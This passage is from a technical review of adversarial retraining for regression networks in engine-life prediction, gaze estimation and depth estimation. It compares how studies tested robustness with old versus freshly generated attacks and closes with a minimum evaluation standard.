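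The detector learns only from clean data and flags samples that are unlike that data. It describes each sample by 37 features: eight simple statistics such as the mean and range, four measures of how irregular the signal is, and 25 numbers from an autoencoder. Local outlier factor (LOF) then flags samples that lie in a much emptier region than their nearest neighbours do. Flagged samples go to the retrained network and all others to the original.

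Gungor and colleagues score the detector by

F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

where the precision P is the share of flagged samples that are attacks, and the recall R is the share of attacks that the detector flags. F2 gives recall more weight because a missed attack is usually worse than a false alarm. LOF averaged 89%, against 63% for a one-class support vector machine. Its score reached 100% on FD001 but only 80% on FD004.

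On FD003, LOF scored 78% when 1% of samples were attacks and 98% when 20% were. The score would rise like this even if LOF detected attacks equally well at both rates. A detector that always catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1.4% of clean samples would also score 78% and 98%, because at the 1% rate its false alarms would outnumber the real attacks. These scores alone therefore don't support Gungor and colleagues' conclusion that scarce attacks are harder to recognise. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the detector setting that worked best on labelled attacks, and an operator would have to choose the setting without those labels.

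The next table compares the combined system with ordinary training and single retraining on test sets containing 1% to 20% attacked samples. The first two columns of figures give the range of average reductions in RMSE across the three attacks.

| Dataset | Reduction against ordinary training (%) | Reduction against retraining (%) | Largest reduction against retraining (%) | Implied rise in clean RMSE from retraining (%) |
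|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 21.2–33.0 | 15.4–21.4 | 27.3 | 38 or more |
| FD002 | 40.5–48.6 | 34.6–36.5 | 39.6 | 66 or more |
| FD003 | 42.7–49.0 | 29.5–33.7 | 40.3 | 68 or more |
| FD004 | 34.9–38.5 | 31.3–34.7 | 52.0 | 108 or more |

The last column is estimated from the one before it, assuming a perfect detector. Such a detector sends every attacked sample to the retrained network and every clean one to the original. The combined system then matches retraining alone on attacked samples, so its whole advantage must come from clean ones. On FD004 its RMSE fell to 48% of the retrained network's, so the original network's clean RMSE must be at most about 48% of the retrained one's. Retraining must have at least roughly doubled the clean error. If the detector made mistakes, the true increase would normally be larger.

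So the 52% gain over retraining is large mostly because this retraining reduced accuracy so much. The detector would add less to a retraining method that preserved more accuracy.

### Retraining with little loss on clean data

In *RobustPdM*, Kundu, Siddique and colleagues (2023) retrained four networks on FD001 without a detector, and their error on clean data barely rose. They had trained the original networks for 100 to 150 epochs but do not report the length of the retraining. Their tests used the 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data, whose remaining life is easier to predict. The strongest attack was PGD restarted from several random points, with a budget of 0.3 on normalised readings. The table gives RMSE in cycles for networks retrained and tested at that budget.

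| Network | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 45.38 | 8.20 | 8.68 | 0.98 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 42.38 | 6.08 | 7.01 | 0.97 |
| Two-way LSTM | 5.81 | 41.03 | 6.06 | 7.00 | 0.97 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 40.56 | 5.97 | 7.03 | 0.96 |

Retraining raised error on clean data by only 3.5% to 4.3%. The attack then added about one cycle of error or less, which looks too small for an attack remade against the retrained models. The results for Galib and Bashyal's temperature forecasters looked too good for the same reason. Kundu and colleagues made their training samples once and do not report remaking the test attacks.

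They also propose a variant that replaces the weights with a quadratic approximation during retraining, and credit it with 11 times the robustness of the ordinary method. The difference is small. For the CNN under BIM, the variant left the error 0.37 cycles above the original clean level, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary method. The 11 seems to come from subtracting a 43-fold improvement from a 54-fold one.

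Neither result shows how much clean accuracy a model must lose when it is retrained on engine data. The two studies differ in their test engines, attack budgets and sources of perturbed samples, and perhaps in how much clean data they used.

### When the detector is wrong

Suppose a fraction p of samples are attacks, and the detector catches a share R of them and wrongly flags a share r of the clean ones. Let c₀ and a₀ be the original network's RMSE on clean and attacked samples, and c₁ and a₁ the retrained network's. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the size of the prediction errors, the combined system has

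MSE = (1 − p)·[(1 − r)·c₀² + r·c₁²] + p·[R·a₁² + (1 − R)·a₀²]

Suppose 5% of samples are attacked, and the original network's error is 15 cycles on clean samples and 90 on attacked ones, while the retrained network's errors are 21 and 54. Retraining cuts the attacked error by 40% and raises the clean error by 40%, close to the minimum implied for FD001.

| System | RMSE (cycles) |
|---|---|
| Original network alone | 24.9 |
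| Retrained network alone | 23.8 |
| Both, perfect detector | 19.0 |
| Both, 20% of clean samples wrongly flagged | 20.0 |
| Both, 20% of attacks missed | 20.3 |
| Both, all attacks missed | 24.9 |

One missed attack adds 24 times as much squared error as one false alarm, but clean samples are 19 times as common, so the two mistakes add similar total error when their rates are equal. The system still works fairly well with a mediocre detector. If retraining had raised the error on clean samples by only 4%, the retrained network alone would have an error of 19.4, and adding even a perfect detector would hardly reduce it.

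RMSE does not fully reflect the danger of a missed attack. Kundu and colleagues describe an engine whose predicted life rose from 125 to 250 cycles under BIM, an error that could delay maintenance until the engine fails. Gungor and colleagues attacked randomly chosen test samples, whereas a saboteur would probably choose engines close to failure. Someone who controls a sensor could also falsify a long run of readings, which might trigger several alarms in a row, or none if the detector misses that kind of change.

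An attacker who also targets the detector is aiming for the bottom row of the table, where an unflagged perturbation reaches the unprotected original network and causes an error of 90 cycles. Retraining without a detector would have held the error to 54 cycles or less, if the perturbation had no special effect on the retrained network. Against such an attacker, adding the detector can leave the system worse off than retraining alone. Evading the detector may require a smaller or smoother perturbation, which would do less damage, but Gungor and colleagues did not test how much less.

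The attacker can also ignore the detector and design the perturbation against the retrained network, because flagged samples are sent there. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a different detector and adversarial training separately on the same FD001 data. Each almost always stopped a fixed attack, but failed on about half of healthy engine samples once the attacker adapted to it.

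## Gaze-estimation networks trained without extra gradient passes

In-loop adversarial training with PGD needs several extra gradient computations per weight update to make the perturbed samples. The engine-life studies avoided repeating this work by making their samples only once. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, kept remaking the samples during training but used free adversarial training, which gets the perturbation from the same gradient computation that updates the weights. Across four networks, the recovered share ranged from 0.17 to 0.71 at the smallest attack budget they report.

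### The task and the attack

A gaze-estimation network takes an image of a face or an eye and predicts the direction in which the person is looking, as an angle up or down and an angle left or right. The error is the angle between the predicted direction g and the true direction y:

error = arccos( (g · y) ÷ (‖g‖ ‖y‖) )

Xu and colleagues attacked four gaze-estimation designs. Full-Face uses the whole face, Gaze-Net uses a single eye, RT-GENE uses both eyes, and CA-Net uses both eyes and the face. The researchers trained RT-GENE once with data augmentation, which adds variations of the training images, and once without it.

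The attacker chooses a target gaze direction and uses BIM to move the prediction towards it, with each step chosen to reduce the angle between the two. The four targets combine 45° up or down with 45° left or right. Step sizes and budgets are measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The test attacks on the retrained networks used steps of 0.125, with 256 steps for a budget of 16. Against Full-Face without a defence, a budget of only 4 brought predictions to an average of 1.3° from the target.

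### Reusing the backward pass

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, designed the method for image classifiers. Ordinary training runs a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss for the weights. The same backward pass can also supply the gradient for the input pixels at very little extra cost. The algorithm has four steps:

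1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get both gradients.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss, and change δ to raise it: δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(∇ₓL)).
4. Do this m times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and keep δ as its starting point.

One backward pass allows only one update of δ, which makes a weak attack, so the trainer repeats each batch m times in a row to strengthen it. To keep the total number of updates the same, it divides the number of epochs by m. Full-Face normally trains for 15 epochs, so with m = 5 it trains for 3 and still processes every image 15 times. Gaze-Net goes from 20 epochs to 4 in the same way. Both versions of RT-GENE used m = 1 and so kept their original 5 and 64 epochs.

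The perturbations are always slightly out of date, by one update, because the algorithm changes the weights after computing δ and before using it.

Repeating a batch can lower accuracy even without an attack, since the network may overfit to that batch or forget earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, raising the number of repeats, m, from 2 to 8 increased Shafahi and colleagues' accuracy under PGD from 33.9% to 46.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%. Training with seven-step PGD reached 45.8% under attack and took about seven times as long. On the larger ImageNet collection, accuracy under attack peaked at 43.5% with m = 4 and fell to 40.0% with m = 8. The method remains in use. Awad and colleagues trained their robust classifiers with it, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline, with m = 8 and 10 epochs.

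Xu and colleagues used a smaller step than the original method, which could matter a lot. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that each step in the original method has the full size ε, so δ reaches the edge of the budget in one step. For Full-Face, Xu and colleagues set a training budget of 64 but a step of 0.25, so five repeats can change a pixel by at most 1.25. The perturbation can approach the size of the test attacks only if it carries over from batch to batch, and then most of it comes from other images. They do not state whether it carries over. If they reset it to zero for each batch and followed the original order of steps, RT-GENE with m = 1 would have trained only on clean images. RT-GENE's results make that unlikely, but the size of the perturbations it trained on is unknown.

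### A penalty for inconsistent predictions

The loss also differs from the usual one. For a clean image x and its perturbed copy x′, it is

L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary error on the clean image. The second penalises the gap between the clean and perturbed images' predictions, so the loss never compares the prediction for the perturbed copy directly with the true label.

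This penalty comes from stability training, which Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) developed in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* to protect networks against everyday distortions such as image compression. They used copies with random noise instead of an attack. They had found that ordinary training on noisy copies, a form of data augmentation, damaged an image-ranking network, whose score fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 with the strongest noise. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) found that stability training improved image classifiers' robustness to a broader range of distortions than data augmentation did, and depended less on the choice of settings.

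A network that predicted the same gaze direction for every face would have no gap, so the first term is needed to keep the predictions accurate. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, but its values are not comparable between these networks because they measure error differently. Full-Face uses the absolute error with λ = 0.01, so a gap of 60° counts as much as 0.6° of clean error. Gaze-Net uses the squared error with λ = 0.05, so the same gap counts as much as a clean error of √0.05 × 60, or about 13°. Relative to clean error, the gap was therefore penalized much less in training Full-Face.

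The penalty also reduces the computation saved by free training, because the network has to process the clean image as well as the perturbed one. Zheng and colleagues note that this doubles the batch in the forward pass. They limited the extra computation by adding the penalty only in a final fine-tuning phase and updating only the last layers. Xu and colleagues don't describe any such restriction. They also compute the perturbation from the angular error rather than the training loss, which may require its own backward pass.

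### Errors before and after

The table gives mean errors relative to the true gaze, in degrees. The attacked errors are averages over the four targets at a budget of 16, and the last two columns give the recovered share at budgets of 16 and 64.

| Network | Epochs × repeats | Clean error | Attacked error | Share at 16 | Share at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | 3 × 5 | 2.455 → 2.672 | 60.6 → 50.7 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
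| Gaze-Net | 4 × 5 | 4.565 → 3.905 | 34.5 → 24.8 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| RT-GENE | 5 × 1 | 10.23 → 14.23 | 58.1 → 48.0 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| RT-GENE, augmented | 64 × 1 | 10.87 → 15.54 | 57.7 → 24.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Xu and colleagues do not label the clean errors as such, but the values are far too low to be errors under these attacks.

The augmented RT-GENE recovered the most accuracy under attack, but its clean error also rose the most, by 43%. Its error under attack was still more than twice the original clean error. For someone looking straight ahead at a screen 60 centimetres away, an error of 24.5° misplaces the point of gaze by 27 centimetres. Full-Face and the ordinary RT-GENE kept almost none of their protection at a budget of 64, the nominal training budget for both, which fits the suspicion that the training perturbations were much smaller than their limit.

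The test attacks were almost certainly made against the retrained networks. At a budget of 64, they brought the retrained Full-Face's estimates to within an average of 0.1° of one target and 0.3° of another, and perturbations made against the old weights would be unlikely to land that close. These low shares are therefore better evidence than the much higher ones that Galib and Bashyal obtained on electricity forecasts with attacks made before retraining.

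### Distance from the target and distance from the true gaze

Xu and colleagues also measure how far the attacked prediction lies from the attacker's target. A large distance means that the attacker failed to get the chosen answer, but the prediction may still be badly wrong, because accuracy depends on the distance from the true gaze. For example, if the person looks straight ahead and the attacker aims up and to the left, a prediction far down and to the right is far from both the target and the true gaze.

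At a budget of 16, retraining Full-Face increased the average distance between its predictions and the attacker's target about twelvefold, from 0.9° to 10.4°, but reduced the error against the true gaze by only a sixth. The attack still moved predictions most of the way from the true gaze to the target.

The choice of targets also limits the error measured under attack. Each target is 60° from straight ahead, because cos 45° × cos 45° = 0.5. Once an attack reaches its target, a larger budget adds almost nothing, so the undefended Full-Face had an error of 60.6° at a budget of 16 and 60.7° at 64. An attack that maximizes the error instead can do more damage. In *Adversarial Attack and Training on Deep Learning-based Gaze estimation*, Feng (2023) used untargeted PGD to raise a small network's error from 8.2° to 78.7° with a budget of 5.

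CA-Net's results show that predictions can stay far from an attack's target and still be inaccurate. Xu and colleagues call CA-Net the most robust of the four designs and did not retrain it, since its predictions stayed about 37° from the target even at a budget of 64. But the targets were about 60° from the true gaze, so the predictions must have been at least 20° wrong on average. Xu and colleagues do not report CA-Net's error against the true gaze under attack.

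### What separates the networks

RT-GENE's share was 0.71 with data augmentation and 0.21 without it. Both versions used m = 1, the same training budget and the same λ, but the augmented version trained for 64 epochs instead of 5 and used perturbation steps half the size. Augmentation, longer training and smaller steps could each explain the higher share, alone or together. The two undefended versions had nearly the same error under attack, so augmentation and longer training did not protect the network by themselves. Training the version without augmentation for 64 epochs with the defence would have helped to separate the explanations.

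One sentence in the paper also gives the name "RT-GENE (Augmented)" to the network trained without augmentation. This is probably a mistake, but if it is correct, the network trained for 5 epochs had the best result.

The effect of m is even less clear, because no network was trained with more than one value of it. The highest share and one of the lowest both came with m = 1. Full-Face and Gaze-Net both used m = 5 but differed in their input images, architecture, loss, λ, training budget and step size.

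Gaze-Net is the only network whose clean error fell. The penalty may have stopped it from relying on details of particular people in the training data. Xu, Wang and Lu (2023) apply the same principle in *Learning a Generalized Gaze Estimator from Gaze-Consistent Feature*, though not to resist attacks. They perturb face images with FGSM to disrupt information about identity, expression and lighting, and penalise differences between the network's internal features for the clean and perturbed versions. This improved gaze estimates on datasets the network had not trained on.

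Gaze-Net's improvement of 0.66° is weak support for such an explanation because it comes from a single test person. Full-Face was also tested on one person, and RT-GENE on one fold of its data. Results can vary between folds. At a budget of 64, attacks on the undefended, augmented RT-GENE ended 1.2° from the target on the fold used here and 3.2° across all folds. Xu and colleagues chose each network's training settings to get the strongest defence, and they mention no separate validation data for that choice. The shares could therefore be somewhat optimistic, although the researchers write that they did not reach the best possible defence.

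### Other work on gaze and pose

Little other research tests retraining on gaze estimation. *A Generalized and Robust Method Towards Practical Gaze Estimation on Smart Phone* (2019) adapted adversarial training to a loss that treats gaze positions as ordered bins, and improved robustness at a similar level of accuracy. Feng replaced every training image with a PGD-perturbed copy, which defended against some attacks but did not return the error to its original level. *SecureGaze* (2025) studies a different threat, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. It adapted seven defences from classification and found them ineffective for gaze, so defences that work for classification may not work for regression.

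Pose estimation, which locates the joints of a person's body, has a similar gap. *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, found that robustness studies usually cover 2D poses and rarely 3D. In the main comparison it cites, networks that regress joint positions directly were less robust than those that produce a map of likely positions for each joint. *SHARE* (2024) fine-tunes regression models adversarially, but against unfavourable camera angles rather than altered pixels.

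### Depth from camera images

The strongest results come from networks that estimate the distance to every point in an image. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two such networks for 3 epochs. They inserted a picture of a car into street scenes at random distances and angles, and altered the car to make the network overestimate its distance. They generated new alterations against the current network at each step.

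Their training needs no measured depths as labels, because it derives the loss from the geometry of two neighbouring views of the same scene. The network predicts depths from a perturbed version of one view, and the method uses those depths to rebuild that view from pixels of the other. Wrong depths put pixels in the wrong places, so the loss is the difference between the rebuilt view and the clean original.

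They compared this with two alternatives. One trains the network to predict the same depths on perturbed images as the original network predicted on clean ones, which resembles the gaze penalty except that the reference stays fixed. The other aligns the network's internal features for clean and perturbed images. The table gives errors in metres for the Monodepth2 network. The attacked columns show how far the perturbation moved each network's prediction from its own clean prediction, so they don't include the network's error on clean images.

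| Training | Clean error | A tenth of the car's pixels altered | PGD, budget 0.1 on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.125 | 6.08 | 11.68 |
| Rebuilding the view | 2.160 | 0.25 | 1.53 |
| Original predictions as labels | 2.162 | 0.94 | 2.53 |
| Aligned features | 3.218 | 1.75 | 12.74 |

Rebuilding the view removed 96% of the shift from altered pixels and 87% of the shift from PGD, while clean error rose by less than 2%. Aligning features performed worst on every measure and gave no protection from PGD. Replacing the original network's predictions with measured depths reduced the two shifts only modestly, from 0.94 to 0.75 and from 2.53 to 2.44.

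Training from random weights for 20 epochs made the network more robust than fine-tuning for 3 epochs, especially against strong attacks, but it raised the clean error to 2.468 and took about 70 hours instead of 10.

The training used only one car, and protection was weaker for other objects. For a traffic barrier, the attack still shifted the depth by 1.62 metres, down from 4.48. The fresh attacks also did not find the worst case. Perturbations made against the retrained network moved its predictions by 0.25 metres, but those made against the network in the table's third row moved them by 0.29. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who uses perturbations made against another network, so a better search might reveal more weakness. The gap is too small to overturn the finding.

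Adversarial training went badly for stereo networks, which estimate depth by matching images from two cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) trained three of them for 6,000 steps on patches made with 20-step PGD. The predictions of PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo became unusable, and smaller learning rates did not fix this. The third network, Mocha, stayed accurate on clean images but remained vulnerable to patterned patches found in an earlier search.

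Retraining isn't practical for many newer systems, which freeze the weights of a large pretrained vision model and train only a small output layer for each task. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked such a system using PGD with a perturbation budget of 3/255, which raised its depth RMSE from 0.55 to 6.41. They consider adversarial training too computationally demanding for large-scale pretraining and incompatible with frozen models. Their alternative reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With three levels, the RMSE was 0.59 on clean images and 0.64 under PGD, but 0.87 under an attack designed to survive changes to the image.

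## Old attacks and fresh attacks give different verdicts

Gungor and colleagues probably tested their engine networks on perturbations made before retraining, while Xu and colleagues almost certainly generated new attacks against their retrained gaze networks. A retrained network can withstand the old perturbations but fail against new ones, because retraining changes its gradients and an attacker with access to the new weights can use those gradients to craft new perturbations.

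### How a network can pass the old test

Let g be the gradient of the retrained network's output at some input, and let G be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A small perturbation δ moves the output by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, so a fresh one-step attack with budget ε moves it by about εG. A stored perturbation still has the signs of the old gradient. If s is the share of G that belongs to features whose sign has not changed, the stored perturbation moves the output by about

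(2s − 1) · εG

At s = 0.5 the old attack has no effect, however large G is. This happened in the two-weight example, where retraining changed the gradient from (3, −2) to (0.5, 0.5). Training on stored samples favors values of s close to 0.5, whether or not G shrinks.

A network can also pass a test on old attacks by shifting its clean predictions. The two-weight network that continued training from (3, −2) without clean data kept the signs of both weights, so the old attack still raised its output by about 0.5. But its clean prediction had dropped from 1 to 0.51, so the attack pushed the output back to the correct value.

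Even a network with no adversarial training may pass a test that reuses perturbations made on another network. Manoj and colleagues attacked their larger M-MMSE network, which had no defence, with perturbations made on the smaller one. These succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time at a budget of 0.3 metres, because they were made on a different network. Perturbations made on the larger network itself succeeded 91% of the time at a smaller budget of 0.2 metres.

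An old-attack test therefore needs a control, which is an ordinary network trained from new random weights on clean data. If the stored perturbations do little harm to that network too, adversarial retraining explains little of the improvement. Galib and Bashyal, who trained new forecasting networks and tested them on old perturbations, report no such control.

### An experiment with both tests

The clearest comparison comes from image classification. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) added 50,000 adversarial images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and retrained a VGG16 classifier. They tested it on 10,000 adversarial test images made before retraining, then ran new attacks on the retrained classifier. The fooling rate in the table is the share of images on which an attack succeeds.

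| Attack | Fooling rate before (%) | Accuracy on old adversarial images after (%) | Fooling rate after, new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 90.8 | 99 |
| DeepFool | 99 | 90.1 | 99 |
| FGSM | 92.8 | 90.2 | 44.7 |
| GAP | 82 | 91.1 | 13 |

On the old images, all four defences look equally good, and nearly as good as the original classifier's 92.4% on clean images. Under the new attacks, their results differ widely. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, TinyImageNet. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner still fooled the retrained classifier 99% of the time, while FGSM's fooling rate fell from 98% to 48% and GAP's from 92% to 22%. More adversarial images helped little against FGSM, whose fooling rate on CIFAR-10 was 47.8% with 9,000 images instead of 50,000.

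Thakur and colleagues correctly explain that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner succeed because they use the gradients of the retrained network, but the 99% fooling rate exaggerates the failure of retraining. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and have no fixed budget, so they can keep going until they succeed. Retraining might have doubled the perturbation they needed without lowering the fooling rate at all. Thakur and colleagues do not report perturbation sizes before and after retraining. The fooling rate of FGSM, which had a fixed budget of 0.07, fell by half.

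The GAP result may overstate the benefit of retraining. GAP uses a generator to make one perturbation for all images, and Thakur and colleagues do not describe training a new generator against the retrained classifier. In the steering study, retraining did far less to stop AdvGAN_uni, which makes its perturbation the same way, though that attack may have had a much larger budget.

Thakur and colleagues nevertheless conclude that retraining is an easy defence, because they consider continuous access to a network's gradients a strong assumption. They underrate an attacker who trains a substitute network, retrains it in the same way and crafts fresh attacks against it. They did not test such an attacker.

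### What carries over to regression

The mechanism does not depend on classes. The formula with s and G describes a continuous output, so it fits a regression network more directly than a classifier.

The optimisation attack of Deng and colleagues also has no fixed limit on the size of its perturbation, so its high success rate after retraining does not show whether it had to alter the images more than before.

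The gap between results on old and fresh attacks could be wider for regression models than for classifiers. Perturbations transfer poorly between steering networks, which contradicts earlier results on classifiers, and Deng and colleagues suggest that different regression networks fit different surfaces to the data. If retraining also changes the surface a network fits, old perturbations would become much less effective even if the network were no more robust.

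However, even the best fresh attack may do little harm to a regression network when the correct answer changes slowly with the input, as in power allocation. A classifier can't be slightly wrong in this way, because an input that crosses a decision boundary gets a different label.

### The five cases by type of test

The table sorts the five main studies by the attacks they used after retraining. The recovered shares come from the earlier sections and are for the larger budgets in power allocation and a budget of 16 in gaze.

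| Case | Test attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Probably fresh, except for IT-FGSM, where it is unclear | Clear gain against one attack of five |
| Transmission power | Almost certainly fresh | Share of 0.73 to about 0.97 |
| Forecasting | Old | Median shares of 0.30 to 0.87 |
| Engine life | Probably old | Share of very roughly 0.5 |
| Gaze | Almost certainly fresh | Share of 0.17 to 0.71 |

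The transfer results for steering support this reading for AdvGAN and both universal attacks. Opt_uni perturbations made on one steering network succeeded against another at most 30% of the time, and AdvGAN_uni perturbations at most 8.4%. Both attacks had far higher success rates against the retrained networks.

The best and the worst recoveries both come from tests with fresh attacks, so the type of test alone doesn't explain why the studies disagree. The number of inputs and the size of the perturbations probably matter more. The power networks have 40 inputs and were tested with tiny perturbations, while the steering networks have 49,152 inputs, which some attacks changed a great deal.

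The distinction still affects how far to trust the forecasting and engine results, which would probably show less recovery under fresh attacks. How much less is unknown, because none of the five studies reports both tests on the same retrained network. Galib and Bashyal's one classification task, which detects from brain recordings whether a person's eyes are open, may illustrate how much old attacks can overstate recovery. BIM lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 82.46% to 72.83%, and retraining returned it to exactly 82.46%.

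### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

When a fresh attack succeeds, an obvious response is to add the new perturbed samples to the training set and retrain again. The two-weight example shows what can happen. Each row describes the network that best fits all the stored points after adding the strongest attack on the previous network, with the label 1.

| Round | Point added | Weights | Clean error | Error on fresh attack |
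|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (3, −2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (1.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1.1, 1.1) | (0.72, 0.23) | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.53, 0.46) | 0.01 | 0.106 |

The first round brings nearly all the benefit. The second makes the network worse, because two thermometers that both read 1.1 look exactly the same as they would in a warmer room, and training on them with the label 1 makes the network predict too low. The attacker then lowers both readings. The third round adds that attack to the training set and largely corrects this bias. After that, the strongest attack is one already in the training set, so further rounds add nothing new.

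Shorter rounds bring the procedure closer to in-loop training, and the two are the same if each round lasts one weight update and then discards its perturbed samples. During long rounds, the network trains on increasingly outdated attacks, but storing samples also keeps earlier attacks in the training data.

In *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers against a different attack in each round, first FGSM, then two others and finally PGD. Each round started from the previous round's weights. Later rounds tended to erase protection against earlier attacks, so the team made 80% of each round's perturbed data with the current attack and 20% with the earlier ones. Robustness across the four attacks rose by an average of 6.2% on handwritten digits, 5.1% on house numbers and 2.7% on CIFAR-10.

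### Keeping protection against earlier attacks

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured this forgetting in more detail, again on image classifiers. They trained a network for 100 epochs against a first attack, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs each time a new attack appeared. In both stages, they regenerated the perturbations during training.

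Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · (largest distance between h(x′) and h(x) over permitted x′)

where h gives the network's raw scores for the classes and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A theorem motivates it. Each attack can raise the loss above its clean value only as far as it can move the scores, provided the loss changes no faster than some fixed rate. The gap between the losses under two attacks is therefore limited by how far both can move the scores, plus a term for sampling error. In a regression network, the distance would simply be the change in the prediction, much like the penalty that Xu and colleagues used for gaze. Squared error satisfies the condition only if the prediction errors have an upper limit.

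On CIFAR-10, the first attack changed pixel values within a limit on the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The second, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy under the first attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty in both stages, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.2%.

Two more rounds followed, the first with an attack that limits the change to each pixel and the second with an attack on colours. The table shows how much protection against StAdv remained. "Replay" means that each batch used one of the attacks met so far, and attacks that still caused large errors were chosen more often. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four attacks on it.

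| Fine-tuning | StAdv accuracy after its own round (%) | After the third attack (%) | After the fourth (%) | All four attacks, at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 61.5 | 47.3 | 25.8 | 19.2 |
| Replay | 54.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 29.4 |
| Replay, with penalty | 65.1 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 34.9 |

By the end, replay helped more than the penalty, and combining the two helped most. The combination did not clearly beat training a new network against all four attacks at once. The best network trained that way withstood all four on 37.4% of images, though its average accuracy across the attacks was lower, at 54.2% compared with 58.9% for the combination. On the other two datasets, training from scratch worked better.

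### Inputs that lose protection in an update

A retrained network can be more robust on average and still fail on inputs that its predecessor handled. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, measured this by replacing one robust image classifier with another. They attacked both on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a 50-step attack optimised separately for each classifier. Even when the new classifier was more robust overall, roughly 2% to 6% of all the images became newly vulnerable. In one replacement, the attack's success rate fell from 41.6% to 40.7%, but 6.3% of the images became newly vulnerable.

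Their method fine-tunes the new classifier adversarially and penalises it for departing from the old classifier's scores on images where the old one resisted attack. Compared with simply swapping the classifiers, this reduced the share of newly vulnerable images by an average of only 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on ImageNet. The sampling error for a single update was about 0.5 points.

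Fine-tuning without adversarial examples did far more damage to robustness. In one CIFAR-10 update, 12 epochs of such fine-tuning reduced the error on clean images from 12.9% to 5.4% but raised the error under attack from 40.7% to 84.1%. An engineer who updates a robust network on new clean data could lose most of its protection while its accuracy on clean data improves.

Angioni and colleagues call this loss a "regression of robustness", meaning a decline, but they did not test regression models. The same loss could easily go unnoticed in an RMSE, since large gains on some inputs can outweigh new failures on others. Studies of regression models could report the share of test inputs whose error under a fresh attack rose after retraining. In engine studies, increases for engines close to failure would matter most.

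### A regression model that anticipates the attacker

In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025), Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho build the attacker's response into the training problem. Their example is a house owner who reports a shorter distance to the station to get a higher valuation. The surveyor chooses the weights w first, and the owner then falsifies the data X in response:

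minimise over w: the largest F(w, X) over all X in S(w)

F is the surveyor's squared error on ordinary and falsified data together. S(w) contains the falsified data that bring the prediction closest to the owner's target while staying similar enough to the truth. The problem is bilevel because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker here wants a particular answer, rather than the largest possible error as in the min-max objective. If several falsifications serve the owner equally well, the surveyor prepares for the most harmful one.

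The predictor is linear, so the results do not show how the method would work on a deep network. Benfield and colleagues tested the method on the quality scores of 4,898 wines and the prices of 414 houses. They falsified a tenth of the test samples, with targets two standard deviations above the correct values. The mean squared error was lower than with ordinary linear regression and an older bilevel method at the best settings, which let the attacker control only one training sample for wine and two for houses. When the attacker controlled many more, the advantage over ordinary regression largely disappeared. Benfield and colleagues do not mention separate validation data for choosing these settings.

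The similarity limit is also weaker than it looks, because cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. An owner who doubled every feature would keep a perfect similarity of 1 and double a linear prediction. By multiplying the features by the right factor, the owner could usually hit the target exactly, so the surveyor's error on that house would be the same for almost any weights.

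Benfield and colleagues calculated the test attacks from a set of initial weights, apparently not those of the finished model. Their training assumes an attacker who responds to the new model, but the test does not include such an attacker, so its results belong with the old-attack tests.

### The minimum test for restored accuracy

A claim that retraining restores a regression network's accuracy needs at least the following evidence:

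1. The clean error before and after retraining, on the same test inputs. This exposes a network that handles attacks by shifting its ordinary predictions.
2. Fresh attacks with many small steps, calculated from the retrained weights. They should try to push the output both up and down, with enough steps that adding more no longer raises the error. One step is too few, as FGSM's low success against the larger retrained M-MMSE network showed.
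3. Several random restarts, keeping the worst result for each input. A single start can land where the gradient is zero or misleading.
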